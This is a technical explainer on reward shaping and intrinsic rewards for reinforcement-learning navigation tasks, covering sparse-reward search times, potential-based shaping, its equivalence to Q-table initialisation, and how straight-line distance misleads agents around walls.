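# Reward shaping in navigation tasks and the case for intrinsic rewards

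## Why an agent rewarded only at the goal learns slowly

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Navigation is one of its standard test problems. For example, a simulated robot has to cross a building, or a game character has to reach a door several rooms away. The simplest reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. This defines the task exactly, but the agent can learn nothing from it until it first reaches the goal. Designers commonly address this with reward shaping, which adds rewards that guide the agent towards the goal, or with intrinsic rewards, which the agent receives for exploring, regardless of where the goal is.

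### Navigation as a decision process

Researchers usually write a navigation task as a Markov decision process, with a set of states (the places where the agent can be, perhaps with its heading or speed) and a set of actions (the moves). Transition probabilities give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. They depend only on s and a, not on how the agent got to s. Each move also brings a reward. An episode is one attempt, from a start state until the agent reaches the goal or time runs out. The reward that defines the task is called the task reward or extrinsic reward. It is sparse when it is zero almost everywhere, so the agent learns nothing from most attempts.

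The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A good policy has a high expected return, where the return of an episode is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes late rewards count for less than early ones. An agent that receives 1 on reaching the goal at its d-th move has a return of γ^(d−1). With γ = 0.95, a goal 20 moves away is worth about 0.38, and a shorter route is worth more.

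The optimal value function V* gives the best expected return obtainable from each state. Q*(s, a) gives the best expected return after taking action a in state s. Knowing Q* is enough to solve the task, because the best action in any state is the one with the largest Q*.

### Learning before the first reward

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, builds up an estimate of Q* in a table with one entry for each state and action. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the agent updates one entry:

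Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

The maximum is over the actions b available in s′, and the learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. Each update moves the value of an action towards the reward it just brought plus the discounted value of the best next action.

If the table starts at zero, every update before the agent first reaches the goal leaves the table unchanged, because the reward and the best next value are both 0. Whitehead (1991) concluded that the agent is on a random walk until its first success. This assumes that the agent breaks ties at random. Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, points out that an agent with a fixed order of preference among equal actions could circle forever.

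The first success doesn't help much either, because it changes only the agent's value estimate for the final move. Each later success can extend the update back by one move, so in a corridor of 20 moves, the agent must reach the goal 20 times before its estimate for the first move changes.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, without the table. The policy has numerical parameters, often the weights of a neural network, and after some episodes the method shifts them so that actions followed by a high return become more likely. Each action contributes the direction that makes it more probable, multiplied by the return that followed. If every return was zero, the parameters don't change, whether the agent stopped one step short of the goal or never left the start. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that for a chain of states with the reward at the far end,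 the gradient and many of its higher derivatives are exponentially small in the length of the chain. A method that looks for a point with a small gradient will therefore stop at the useless policy it began with.

In practice, the updates are rarely exactly zero because the estimates are noisy, but noise alone may not lead the agent to a useful policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Complete Exploration* (2020) treats the resulting updates as a random walk in parameter space. In three or more dimensions, such a walk can drift away and never return, and the probability that it ever reaches the region of useful policies is below 1.

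### Two random searches

How long does the first success take by luck? It depends heavily on what a mistake costs.

Take a corridor with a wall behind the start and the goal N moves ahead. The agent steps forward or back with equal chance, except at the wall, where it can only go forward. Let h(k) be the average number of moves it needs to get from cell k to cell k + 1. At the wall, h(0) = 1. Anywhere else, half of the first moves succeed at once, and the other half put the agent on cell k − 1, from which it has to get back to k and then start over:

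h(k) = 1 + ½ [h(k − 1) + h(k)], which gives h(k) = h(k − 1) + 2.

So the cells take 1, 3, 5, 7 … moves, and the first N odd numbers add up to N². Lovász (1993), in *Random Walks on Graphs*, reaches the same formula by a slightly different route. For N = 20 the agent needs 400 moves on average, against 20 for one that knows the way. (If it can also waste moves by bumping into the wall, the figure is 420.)

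If every wrong move instead sends the agent back to the start, an agent choosing at random between two actions needs N correct choices in a row, which has probability 1/2^N. For N = 20, that is one attempt in 1,048,576. Koenig gives the average number of moves for a chain of this kind with n states, where the start state offers only the forward move, as 3·2^(n−2) − 2. With twenty real choices, n = 22 and the average is about 3.1 million moves. Adding one state to the chain roughly doubles that average, whereas lengthening the corridor from 20 to 21 adds 41 moves.

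In ordinary mazes, as in the corridor, a random walk reaches the goal in polynomial time. Koenig shows that if the agent can reverse every move, as on a grid, the average number of moves it needs is at most proportional to the cube of the number of states. Most layouts take fewer, but a densely connected hub with one long path leading out of it does take cubic time. For a graph of 1,000 nodes, the sharpest general bound Lovász reports is roughly 148 million moves, so polynomial search can still be far too slow to use.

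Search time grows exponentially only if some moves set the agent back, as when it falls into a pit or loses its balance. These setbacks don't have to be full resets. In Koenig's "quicksand chain", each state has two actions that lead one step back and one that leads one step forward, so a single forward move undoes a mistake. A random walk through 20 such states still takes about 2.1 million moves. Whitehead found that even a slight bias away from the goal is enough. If the agent starts 10 steps from the goal and a random move has a 55% chance of leading away from it, the expected search time rises sharply once the agent has even a little room to wander farther from the goal.

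Chains like these have become common test problems. However, *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018) notes that if the correct action is "right" in every state, a neural network easily generalises to "always go right" and suddenly solves the entire chain. The paper avoids this by picking the correct action at random for each state when setting up the task.

### The same goal with a different reward

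Whitehead concluded that pure trial and error scales badly and that agents need teachers. Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons disagreed about the cause. *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) showed that a simple change in the reward or in the initial table eliminates the exponential search without changing the learning algorithm.

They compared two ways of rewarding the same task. The goal reward pays 1 for entering the goal and 0 otherwise. The action penalty charges 1 for every move, so that each reward is −1 until the episode ends. With discounting, both make the shortest path optimal. They differ greatly in how long Q-learning takes to reach the goal for the first time. Koenig's thesis has the fullest account of the results, which hold for n states, deterministic moves, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest current value:

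| Reward | Initial Q-values | Moves before the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | 0 | A random walk, whose average can be exponential in n |
| −1 for every move | 0 | At most of order n³ |
| 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | 1 | At most of order n³ |

The step penalty works because the table starts to change at once. Actions the agent has tried have a value of −1 or lower, while untried ones still have 0, so the agent picks an untried one. Starting the table at 1 under the goal reward has the same effect, because every untried action is valued as highly as reaching the goal until the agent tries it and its value falls. In both cases the initial values are optimistic, meaning at least as high as the true ones. An initial value of 0 is optimistic under the step penalty but pessimistic under the goal reward, where it gives the agent no reason to favour untried actions.

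Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Exploration with and without a Map*, trace Q-learning with the step penalty through a six-state example in which wrong moves lead back to the start, and they break every tie in favour of the wrong move. The agent reaches the goal after 21 moves. By the formula above, a random walk on a reset chain of that size averages 46 moves, and the gap widens very fast as the chain grows.

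The same paper shows that no method that cannot predict an action's effect before trying it can do better than order n³ moves in the worst case. The proof uses a chain in which each state has moves back to all the earlier states and only one move forward. An unlucky agent tries all the backward moves first, and after most of them it has to walk up the chain again. In other state spaces, an agent that builds a map as it explores can still need far fewer moves. Koenig and Simmons describe one that never does worse than Q-learning and needs only order n² moves in a state space where Q-learning can need order n³.

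Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, repeated the comparison on a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95, and the step penalty again led to faster learning. Their results also suggest a second weakness of the goal reward, which remains after the agent has found the goal. The action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best, was about 0.0024 under the goal reward and 0.0485 under the step penalty. Discounting over 59 moves shrinks the final reward so much that right and wrong moves near the start have almost the same value.

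By 1993 it was known that either the penalty or the optimistic table removes the exponential search, even though neither contains any information about where the goal is. But the proofs depend on a table that records every state and action separately, and on moves that always have the same effect. Koenig notes that when moves have random effects, a few unlucky outcomes can make a good action look worse than it is, and an agent that always picks the highest value may never try it again. An agent that steers by camera images has a more basic problem, because it may never see exactly the same input twice and so cannot look up what it has already tried.

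### Shaping rewards and intrinsic rewards

A shaping reward is an extra reward, usually written by a designer, that guides the agent towards the goal during training. A typical one rewards a robot for each metre it moves closer to its destination. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, calls the technique "powerful but precarious", because an arbitrary extra reward can teach the agent to collect that reward and neglect the task.

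Even a reward that leaves the right behaviour optimal can slow learning. Sowerby and colleagues put subgoals on every third state of their 60-state chain and gave each the same reward, slightly higher than the ordinary step penalty. The agent learned more slowly than it did without subgoal rewards. Subgoal rewards that increased towards the goal sped up learning, but the procedure that found them took the target policy as an input, so the researchers had to know what the agent should do before they could compute the rewards.

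Whitehead's own remedy also relies, more openly, on knowing which actions are optimal. He added a critic that gives the agent a positive reward if its last action was optimal and a negative one if it was not, so the critic must be able to recognise the optimal action wherever the agent is. With the critic, search time grows at most linearly with the number of states, even if the critic comments only occasionally. If the agent can also undo its wrong moves, search time depends only on the length of the solution.

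An intrinsic reward depends on the agent's own experience rather than its progress on the task. In a simple example from *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020), a table records how often the agent has taken each action in each state, and the agent gets 0 the first time and −1 for every repeat. Other intrinsic rewards are given for reaching rarely visited states (an exploration bonus) or for observations that the agent predicted badly (curiosity). The designer can define any of these rewards without knowing where the goal is.

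This leads to an argument for intrinsic rewards. A designer must know the way from every state to write a reward that points the agent along it, and that knowledge is the policy the agent was supposed to find. A designer who doesn't have it must guess, and a bad guess can leave the agent worse off than no guidance. So, the argument goes, when the route is unknown, the designer should reward the agent for exploring instead. The first step is weaker if a rough hint helps almost as much as a full solution, or if the designer already has a map. The second step assumes that exploration will bring the agent to the goal in reasonable time, and that the reward there will then outweigh the exploration bonus.

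## The bicycle and the open grid: safe shaping rewards and the circularity

The best-known failure of a shaping reward comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent used Sarsa, a variant of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the action the agent takes next, even if that isn't the best one. It had to learn to balance and to find the goal at the same time, because it couldn't make progress if the bicycle fell over. To guide it, the researchers at first rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away.

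The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes the researchers' explanation that their reward function had rewarded this. The agent collects a reward while the bicycle gets closer to the goal, which is about half of each lap, and receives no penalty while it moves away. If the goal is far away, a circle with a radius of 20 metres brings the bicycle about 40 metres closer and then takes it 40 metres back, so the agent can earn the same reward again on the next lap.

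### Why the circles paid

Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal at the right-hand end. Every move between positions gives a reward of −1, entering the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 to the reward for every move to the right between positions, that move gives 2 while a move to the left still gives −1, so a step right and back gives 1 in total. By repeating this loop, the agent can collect more than any fixed reward for reaching the goal.

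With discounting, whether the bonus does harm depends on the discount factor γ. For an agent that starts at the left-hand end with γ = 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 51 and going straight to the goal about 103, so the bonus does no harm. With γ = 0.999, the values are about 501 and 106, and the best policy never reaches the goal. Testing the bonus only at γ = 0.99 would not reveal this problem.

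Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, work out the general case. The designer assigns each state s a potential Φ(s) that measures how promising it is, such as minus the distance to the goal. For a move from s to s′, a bonus that rewards progress and ignores retreat is max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)). Around any closed loop, the total rise in Φ equals the total fall. The bonus counts only the rises, so every loop gives a positive total bonus unless Φ is constant around it.

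They also tested this bonus on two small grid tasks where the agent must turn round before going back. Shuttling between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, and with γ = 0.99, doing it forever yields a return of up to about 2.0, while reaching the goal yields at most 1. The researchers trained 20 agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, and none learned either task. When the trained agents always took their highest-rated action, they looped in almost every test episode. When the researchers put the same distances into the form described next, all ten agents learned one task and seven of ten learned the other.

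### A reward that cancels around every loop

The natural fix is to subtract the bonus for an advance when the agent retreats. In Klassen's example, the designer gives the four positions the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move to the right then gives a reward of −1 + 3 = 2, and a move to the left gives −1 − 3 = −4. A round trip totals −2, the same as without the bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. For a move from s to s′, the designer adds

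F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the task reward. The theorem states that every policy that is optimal with F is also optimal without it, and the other way round. It places almost no conditions on Φ, which can be any bounded function of the state. This is potential-based shaping, and the guarantee goes by the name of policy invariance.

The proof is short. It starts from the Bellman equation, which ties the value of an action to the values one move later:

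Q\*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q\*(s′, b) ]

Here E is the average over the states s′ that the action can lead to, and the maximum is over the next action b. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, b) − Φ(s′)) ]

The reward in this second equation is r plus the shaping reward, so Q\* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task. For γ below 1, that equation has only one solution, so Q\* − Φ gives the optimal values of the shaped task. In any state s, shaping lowers the value of every action by the same amount, Φ(s), which leaves the best action unchanged.

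The same argument works for policies that are not optimal. MIT's *Recitation 4 Handout* (2022) shows that shaping changes the value of any policy in state s by exactly −Φ(s). The gap between two policies therefore stays the same, and a policy that is nearly optimal in the shaped task is just as close to optimal in the real one. The handout also considers an agent that receives only the shaping reward, F. Every policy is optimal for that agent, because F alone favors no route over another.

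Adding up the rewards along a path shows where the cancellation comes from. For three moves, with later rewards discounted as usual, the shaping rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The agent receives the potential of each intermediate state when it arrives and gives it back when it leaves. For each path of T moves, the total is therefore γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), regardless of the route or how the agent chose its actions. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use this fact to extend the guarantee to agents that see only a small part of their surroundings, which the original theorem does not cover.

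With discounting, a loop can yield a small positive shaping reward, but the agent can't gain by taking it. A loop of L moves that returns to s yields (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s). This is zero without discounting, but positive with discounting if Φ is negative, as it is when the designer uses minus the distance to the goal. However, the loop also delays everything that comes afterwards. If the potential at the goal is zero, going from s to the goal yields a shaping total of −Φ(s). Going round the loop first reduces this to −γᴸΦ(s), and the loss exactly equals the reward from the loop.

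Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If the added reward does not have the potential-based form, the policy that is optimal with it may be a bad one for the original task "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". In the simplest case, without discounting, any such reward must give different totals for two routes between the same pair of states. One can then build a task in which the route with the smaller total is slightly better, but the added reward makes the agent choose the other.

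This applies to designers who know nothing about the task, and other bonuses can be harmless. The one-sided bonus in Klassen's example was harmless with γ = 0.99, but a designer would need to know the distance to the goal and its reward to determine that. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the potential-based form as the standard way to preserve the optimal policy without assuming anything about how actions change the state. Other forms can also preserve it if the designer makes such assumptions or includes more information in the state.

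### The potential where an episode ends

The agent can still influence one term in the total γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), the potential of the last state. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this can undo the guarantee. In his example, one action leads to a terminal state with no reward and another to a terminal state with a reward of 100. The designer has badly misjudged them and given the first a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. For any γ above 10/99, about 0.1, the agent learns to prefer the terminal state with no reward.

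The agent received the potential of the last state on arrival and kept it, because a state's potential is subtracted only when the agent leaves. Grześ's solution is to set Φ to zero wherever an episode stops, so that the two endings give 0 and 100 again, however wrong the designer's estimates were. He had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final move, but that isn't enough, because the designer could have made the same misjudgement about the states just before the two endings.

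With only one possible ending and no discounting, its potential adds the same amount to every finished episode and can't change any choice. Problems arise when there are several possible endings, and Grześ points out that a time limit creates many. If an episode stops after a fixed number of moves, the agent may be anywhere, and by his rule the potential must be zero there too, though only for that episode. Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead keep the ordinary potential in the last state when time runs out. They show that the error is small, since with their limit of 324 moves and γ = 0.99 the leftover term is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

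If the potential is zero at terminal states and negative everywhere else, a move from state s into any terminal state earns a shaping reward of −Φ(s), which is positive. The agent earns this reward for stepping into a pit as well as for reaching the goal, and the reward is larger the farther the agent is from the goal. Over a whole episode the shaping total is the same for both endings, so shaping never makes the pit the better choice. However, an agent that has just started learning hasn't yet learned these totals, and the immediate reward can draw it towards the pit at first.

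### The 1999 grids

Policy invariance means that a shaping reward does no permanent harm, but it doesn't guarantee that the reward helps. A potential that rises away from the goal also satisfies the theorem, and an agent given one will spend a long time going the wrong way. Bahrpeyma separates two questions, whether a solution of the shaped task also solves the original one and whether the shaped task is easier to solve. There are general answers to the first, but there are fewer results on the second, and each covers a particular kind of shaping.

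Ng and colleagues studied the second question with experiments, which Klassen describes. The agent starts in one corner of a square grid and has to reach the opposite corner. It can try to move in any of the four directions. Each attempt succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise moves the agent in a random direction. Each step gives a reward of −1, without discounting, so V\* is minus the average number of steps the best policy needs.

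The researchers estimated this number. In most cells, an attempt to move towards the goal brings the agent about 0.8 cells closer on average, because the random moves roughly cancel out. The Manhattan distance, the number of rows plus the number of columns still to cross, divided by 0.8 is therefore a fair guess at the steps remaining. This gave them the potential

Φ₀(s) = −(Manhattan distance from s to the goal) / 0.8.

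They compared learning without shaping, with Φ₀, and with half of Φ₀.

Under Φ₀, one cell of progress earns 1/0.8 = 1.25. An attempt to move towards the goal makes 0.8 cells of progress on average, which earns 1 and offsets the cost of the step. The average shaped reward is therefore 0 for heading towards the goal and −2 for heading away. With half of Φ₀, the two averages are −0.5 and −1.5. Heading for the goal still earns more immediate reward on average in every cell, even though the smaller potential underestimates the remaining distance by half.

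A second experiment added numbered flags, which the agent had to pick up in order before going to the goal. The state recorded how many flags it had. Here the researchers used a potential based on subgoals:

Φ₀(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. With no flags, the potential is −0.9t, and each flag raises it by 0.2t. Between flags it doesn't change, so the agent gets no hint about where the next flag is, only a reward when it finds it. The agent can't collect the same flag twice, so there is no loop to exploit. The researchers also tried a more finely tuned estimate, Φ₁.

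Ng and colleagues conclude that distance-based and subgoal-based potentials can substantially reduce learning time. According to Khabibullaev and Dandekar, they also held that shaping can help when the potential is very different from V\*. But a good potential was easy to guess in these grids. As Khabibullaev and Dandekar note, the grids had no walls, so the Manhattan distance equaled the length of the shortest path.

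### Shaping as a head start for the table

Four years after the theorem, Wiewiora found a simpler way to get the same effect. Suppose one Q-learning agent receives the shaping reward and starts with some table Q, while a second receives no shaping reward and starts with Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Φ(s), where Φ(s) is the potential of state s. Wiewiora proved that if both agents have the same experiences, every update changes their tables by the same amount.

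To see this, compare the corrections that the two agents make after a move from s to s′. The first agent corrects its entry in proportion to

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)

and the second in proportion to

r + γ max Q⁺(s′, b) − Q⁺(s, a).

Substituting Q + Φ for Q⁺ turns the second expression into the first, so each update changes both tables by the same amount and the difference between them stays at Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action in a state, and nearly all methods of choosing actions depend only on how the values in a state compare with each other. The two agents therefore behave identically under these methods.

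Shaping is therefore unnecessary for an agent that stores its values in a table, because the designer can write the potential into the table before training starts. It may still be useful when the agent uses a neural network or another approximation, where setting each state's starting value is harder.

The equivalence also explains how a harmless potential can still slow an agent's learning. A potential that is too low has the same effect as pessimistic initial Q-values, and Wiewiora warns designers about this.

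It also connects the two remedies of Koenig and Simmons, the step penalty and the optimistic table. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1). For a step penalty of −1 and γ = 0.9, that potential is 10. Until it first reaches the goal, an agent that receives −1 per step and starts with a table of zeros behaves exactly like an agent that has no step penalty and starts with a table of tens. The equivalence ends at the last move, where proper shaping would subtract the 10 and the step penalty doesn't. In a task with several endings, a step penalty can therefore change which policy is best.

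### Why the ideal potential requires the solution

If the designer can choose any potential, which is the best? Ng and colleagues suggested V\*, the optimal value function itself. The average shaped reward for taking action a in state s is then

E[ r + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s) ] = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s).

This follows from the Bellman equation, because the average of r + γV\*(s′) is Q\*(s, a). V\*(s) is the largest of the values Q\*(s, a), so the difference Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) is zero for an optimal action and negative for every other action. The formula therefore reproduces Whitehead's critic, which told the agent after each move whether the move was optimal.

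In a corridor with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for entering the goal, V\* at distance d from the goal is 0.9 to the power d − 1. The potential at the goal itself is 0.

| Distance to the goal | V\* | Shaped reward for a step towards the goal | Shaped reward for a step away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 |
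| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 ≈ −0.154 |
| 20 | 0.135 | 0 | ≈ −0.026 |

Without shaping, the agent had to reach the goal 20 times before its estimate for a cell 20 moves away began to change. Now it learns from each move immediately, even if it has never seen the goal. It can ignore the future, try both moves in each cell, and keep the one that carries no penalty. In Klassen's terms, shaping has reduced the optimal value of every state to zero, so the agent has nothing to learn about later rewards.

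But the designer had to solve the task first. To write 0.81 in the third row, one has to know that the goal is three moves away by the best route. In a corridor that is a matter of counting. In an unfamiliar maze, it means finding the length of the shortest route from every cell, and anyone who has those lengths can walk to the goal by always moving to the neighbouring cell with the smallest one. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, call this a "circular problem", since the method needs the optimal solution in order to help find it. (Their own way round it is to use the agent's current value estimate as the potential.)

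Even the perfect potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko ran Q-learning on a 25-by-25 grid with Φ = V\*, where each optimal action earns exactly zero, and varied only the starting value of the table. With a start of 1 or −1, the agent had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. A start of 1 is so optimistic that the agent has to try all the actions, perhaps many times. With a start of −1, even a wrong action looks like an improvement, so the agent tends to repeat whichever it tried first. Starting at zero worked well, though untried actions tied with the optimal ones, which kept the agent wandering for a while. The best start was slightly pessimistic about the optimal actions, so that the first one the agent found looked better than the others.

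### How good a guess has to be

The circularity concerns the ideal potential, which a designer may not need. In MIT's example of an agent that has to get from one point to another, the designer can use a reasonable guess that states closer to the goal are worth more, without knowing their exact values.

Suppose that in a simple task each move always has the same effect, and all moves short of the goal bring the same task reward. When an agent compares the actions in one state, r and Φ(s) are the same for each, so the shaped reward is highest for the move to the neighbour with the highest potential. If that neighbour is always one step closer to the goal, an agent that looks only one move ahead will take a shortest route. This depends only on the order of the potentials among neighbours, not their sizes, which is why half of Φ₀ pointed the same way as Φ₀.

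In the corridor, the obvious guess is Φ = −d, where d is the distance to the goal. At distance 3, a step towards the goal earns −0.9 × 2 + 3 = 1.2 and a step away earns −0.9 × 4 + 3 = −0.6. These values are very different from those in the table above, but the agent will still choose correctly.

At distance 12, the two rewards are 2.1 and 0.3. Their order is still right, but now both are positive. The reason is that the shaping reward consists of two parts:

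γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The first part is progress. The second, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out, is a positive reward for every step when the potential is negative, even if the agent bumps into a wall, and it grows with distance from the goal. An agent that tries both moves and compares them still goes the right way. One that starts with a table of zeros and repeats whatever has given a positive reward so far may go the wrong way for some time. With γ = 0.99, the reward for a step away from the goal is positive only when the agent is more than 99 cells from it, so how much this matters depends on the discount factor and map size.

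Müller and Kudenko give a general condition. When Q-learning first tries an action, the action's value rises only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ) times the starting value of the table. Ideally, this would hold for every move to a higher potential and for no other. Potentials that vary smoothly can't achieve this everywhere. If they are negative, a small retreat can earn a reward, and if they are positive, a small advance can incur a penalty. Potentials that grow exponentially towards the goal do better, because whether a move pays then depends on how much closer it gets, and no longer on how far away the agent was. (V\* in the corridor grows in just this way.)

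The scale of the potential is also limited. In a task with a reward of 1 at the goal and a value table initialized to zeros, the last move receives a shaped reward of 1 − Φ(s). If the designer gives the cell next to the goal a potential above 1, the agent receives a penalty the first time it reaches the goal.

Adding a constant to all the potentials except those at the ends of episodes can correct a mismatch with the table's starting values. Müller and Kudenko tested this on a grid where they called the Manhattan distance a "perfect oracle". With a reward of 1 at the goal, they tried three starting values for the table and several constants. The agent learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when the constant matched the starting value.

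With a penalty of 1 per step, the results were less reliable. One constant helped, but with it the agent learned very quickly in some runs and not at all in others. The constant made the potentials strongly negative, so under the rule for terminal states the agent earned a large reward whenever an episode ended, even if time had run out. Some agents kept returning to the cell where an earlier episode had timed out. A guess that orders the states perfectly is therefore enough to point the agent the right way, but the agent may still fail to learn if the potentials are on the wrong scale.

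The reply weakens the circularity less than it seems to. The designer doesn't need the values of V\*, but a potential that orders the neighbours correctly in every state already contains an optimal policy, which is to move to the neighbour with the highest potential. The circularity remains, but it does no harm in an open grid, where the designer can find that policy by subtracting coordinates. The reply would be stronger if a potential that is wrong in some places were still useful.

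Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) examine that case in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*. They start with exploration without a hint, where even the best general-purpose method must, in the worst case, visit every state at least once because the goal could be anywhere. An agent that starts in the middle of a long corridor, with the goal at one end, will explore both halves. With a hint about which end is more promising, it can skip half of the states.

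Their designer supplies a rough value function Ṽ, which may underestimate the true value V\*(s) by at most a factor of β, so V\*(s) is never greater than βṼ(s). The agent uses UCBVI, an established algorithm that estimates the effects of its actions from experience and adds an exploration bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Gupta and colleagues modify it by scaling the bonus by Ṽ, so that the agent explores unpromising states less, and by capping its value estimate for each state at βṼ(s). Although this is not potential-based shaping, it also lets the agent find the optimal policy, because the cap is never below the true value and the bonus fades as the agent gains experience.

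The cap lets the agent rule out actions. Suppose an action would be worth less than V\*(s) even if the state it leads to were as good as the cap permits. After a limited number of tries, the agent's estimate for that action falls below its estimate for the best one, and the agent stops choosing it. The agent also stops visiting any state it could reach only through such actions. It can therefore rule out a large dead end by rejecting the turn at the entrance, without exploring most of what lies beyond.

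The researchers measure the saving by regret, the total return that the agent misses during learning compared with the optimal policy. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the main term in their upper bound is proportional to

H × β × Ṽmax × √(N × A × T)

where H is the length of an episode, Ṽmax the largest value in the hint, A the number of actions and T the number of episodes. N is the number of states that the hint can't rule out. For the ordinary algorithm, N is the number of all states, and H takes the place of βṼmax. Dividing by T gives the average regret per episode. To bring this below a given level, the agent needs a number of episodes proportional to N, so a hint that eliminates three quarters of the states cuts this part of the requirement to a quarter. There is a second term for the cost of ruling actions out. It grows only with the logarithm of T, but it becomes large if β is large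 or if the hint barely separates the bad actions from the good ones.

Simulations on three small mazes were consistent with this. The agent with hints learned with less regret than ordinary UCBVI in all of them, and the cap usually contributed more than the scaled bonus. The gain was large in a double corridor, where the agent starts in the middle and one side is irrelevant. It was much smaller in a single corridor, where there is only one way to explore, so a hint can rule out little. The agent doesn't need to know β in advance. It can choose among several candidate values during training, with similar results unless the hint is very inaccurate.

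How much inaccuracy in the hint the agent could tolerate depended on the layout. In the open grid, the hint's quality hardly mattered until it became very poor, because many routes are equally short and the agent can go around a cell that the hint undervalues. In the corridors, where every route passes through the same few cells, an inaccurate hint slowed learning considerably.

These simulations don't show where a designer would get such a hint. Gupta and colleagues made theirs by multiplying V\* by a random factor in each state, which required solving the mazes first. Their errors were also of a mild kind, because they were independent from cell to cell. A designer who measures straight-line distance and overlooks a wall makes the same error in every cell behind it.

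## A wall between the agent and the goal: straight-line and shortest-path distance

In the open grids used in 1999, the straight-line distance to the goal was also the length of the shortest route. When a wall stands between the agent and the goal, the two distances differ, and a potential based on straight-line distance can lead the agent into a dead end.

### A U-shaped wall

This example uses a grid with eight columns and seven rows, where each cell is written as (column, row) and row 1 is at the top. The agent starts at (1, 4) and the goal is at (8, 4). Between them is a U-shaped wall that opens towards the agent. The back of the U fills column 6 from row 2 to row 6, and its two arms run left along rows 2 and 6 as far as column 3. The agent can walk into the U, but it can reach the goal only by going around the arms, along row 1 or row 7.

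| Cell | Position | Straight-line (Manhattan) distance | Shortest-path distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | Start | 7 | 13 |
| (2, 4) | In front of the opening | 6 | 12 |
| (3, 4) | Just inside the U | 5 | 13 |
| (5, 4) | Against the back of the U | 3 | 15 |
| (2, 2) | Beside the tip of the upper arm | 8 | 10 |
| (2, 1) | At the corner of the detour | 9 | 9 |
| (7, 1) | Past the wall | 4 | 4 |

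Suppose the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal and there is no discounting. Each of the four moves from the start to the back of the U earns 1. To get out, the agent has to make six moves, each with a reward of −1, back through the opening and up to (2, 1), before any move along the detour earns a positive reward. The cell (5, 4) is a local optimum, meaning all the cells next to it have a lower potential. With γ = 0.99, an agent there gets 0.03 each time it bumps into the wall and −0.96 for stepping back.

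Policy invariance still holds. Without discounting, the shaping rewards on every route from the start to the goal add up to 7, so the detour remains the best policy. But an agent that has never reached the goal has seen only the rewards for single moves, not this total. Shaping can therefore change what the agent learns first, how long learning takes, and whether the agent finds the optimal policy within the available training time, even though that policy stays the same.

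Whether the agent escapes the dead end depends on the task reward and the discount factor. By Wiewiora's equivalence, a Q-learning agent with this potential behaves as if its Q-table started at −3 for every action in (5, 4) and −9 for every action in (2, 1). With a step penalty of 1 and no discounting, bumping into the wall lowers that action's value in (5, 4) from −3 towards −4. The values in the dead end keep falling until the detour has a higher value, and the agent leaves. If the only task reward is 1 at the goal and γ = 0.99, bumping into the wall raises the action's value from −3 towards −2.97, so an agent that always takes the highest-valued action keeps bumping into the wall.

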